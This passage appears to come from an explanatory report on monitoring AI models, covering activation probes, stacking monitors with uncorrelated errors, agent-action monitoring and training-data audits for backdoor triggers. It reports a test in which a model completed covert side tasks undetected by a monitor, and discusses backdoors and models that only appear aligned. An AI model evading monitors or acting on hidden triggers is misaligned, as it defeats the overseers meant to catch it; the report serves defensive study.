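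A sensible approach is to start with a linear probe, then try a nonlinear one on the held-out categories where the linear probe fails. If the nonlinear probe succeeds on those categories without new training examples, the concept probably follows a rule that isn't linear. If it succeeds only on familiar categories, it has probably memorised them.

### What can catch the exceptions

A second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier worked better than pairing the two classifiers. Adding activations to text features raised detection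 from 38% to 64% on Gao's high-stakes requests, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, but didn't help on AgentDojo.

In the usual two-stage design, the text classifier receives only what the probe passes on, so an exception with a low probe score never reaches it. Developers could also send the classifier a small random sample of the remaining traffic. This would catch few rare exceptions, but it could reveal a common type of attack that the probe misses.

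Developers also monitor what agents do. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, looking for signs of misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power. Such monitors can also miss misbehaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 completed covert side tasks without alerting a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 in 14% of attempts when it could reason first and 22% when it couldn't.

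Behavioural tests before release don't depend on a readable direction, but they can find a triggered behaviour only if a tester happens to supply the trigger. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that behavioural tests are not robust to a model that only appears to be aligned.

Audits of training data can help with this kind of exception. It may be impossible to predict an arbitrary trigger from the prompts a monitor receives, but the examples that taught the model to respond to it are in the training data as ordinary text. An auditor can search for unusual strings that always come before the same kind of reply. Anthropic reviewed training data as part of its assessment of Mythos 5.1, alongside automated tests of behaviour and analyses of the model's internals. An outside team that has only the finished model can't audit the data, and even a developer may miss a trigger that looks like normal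 text.
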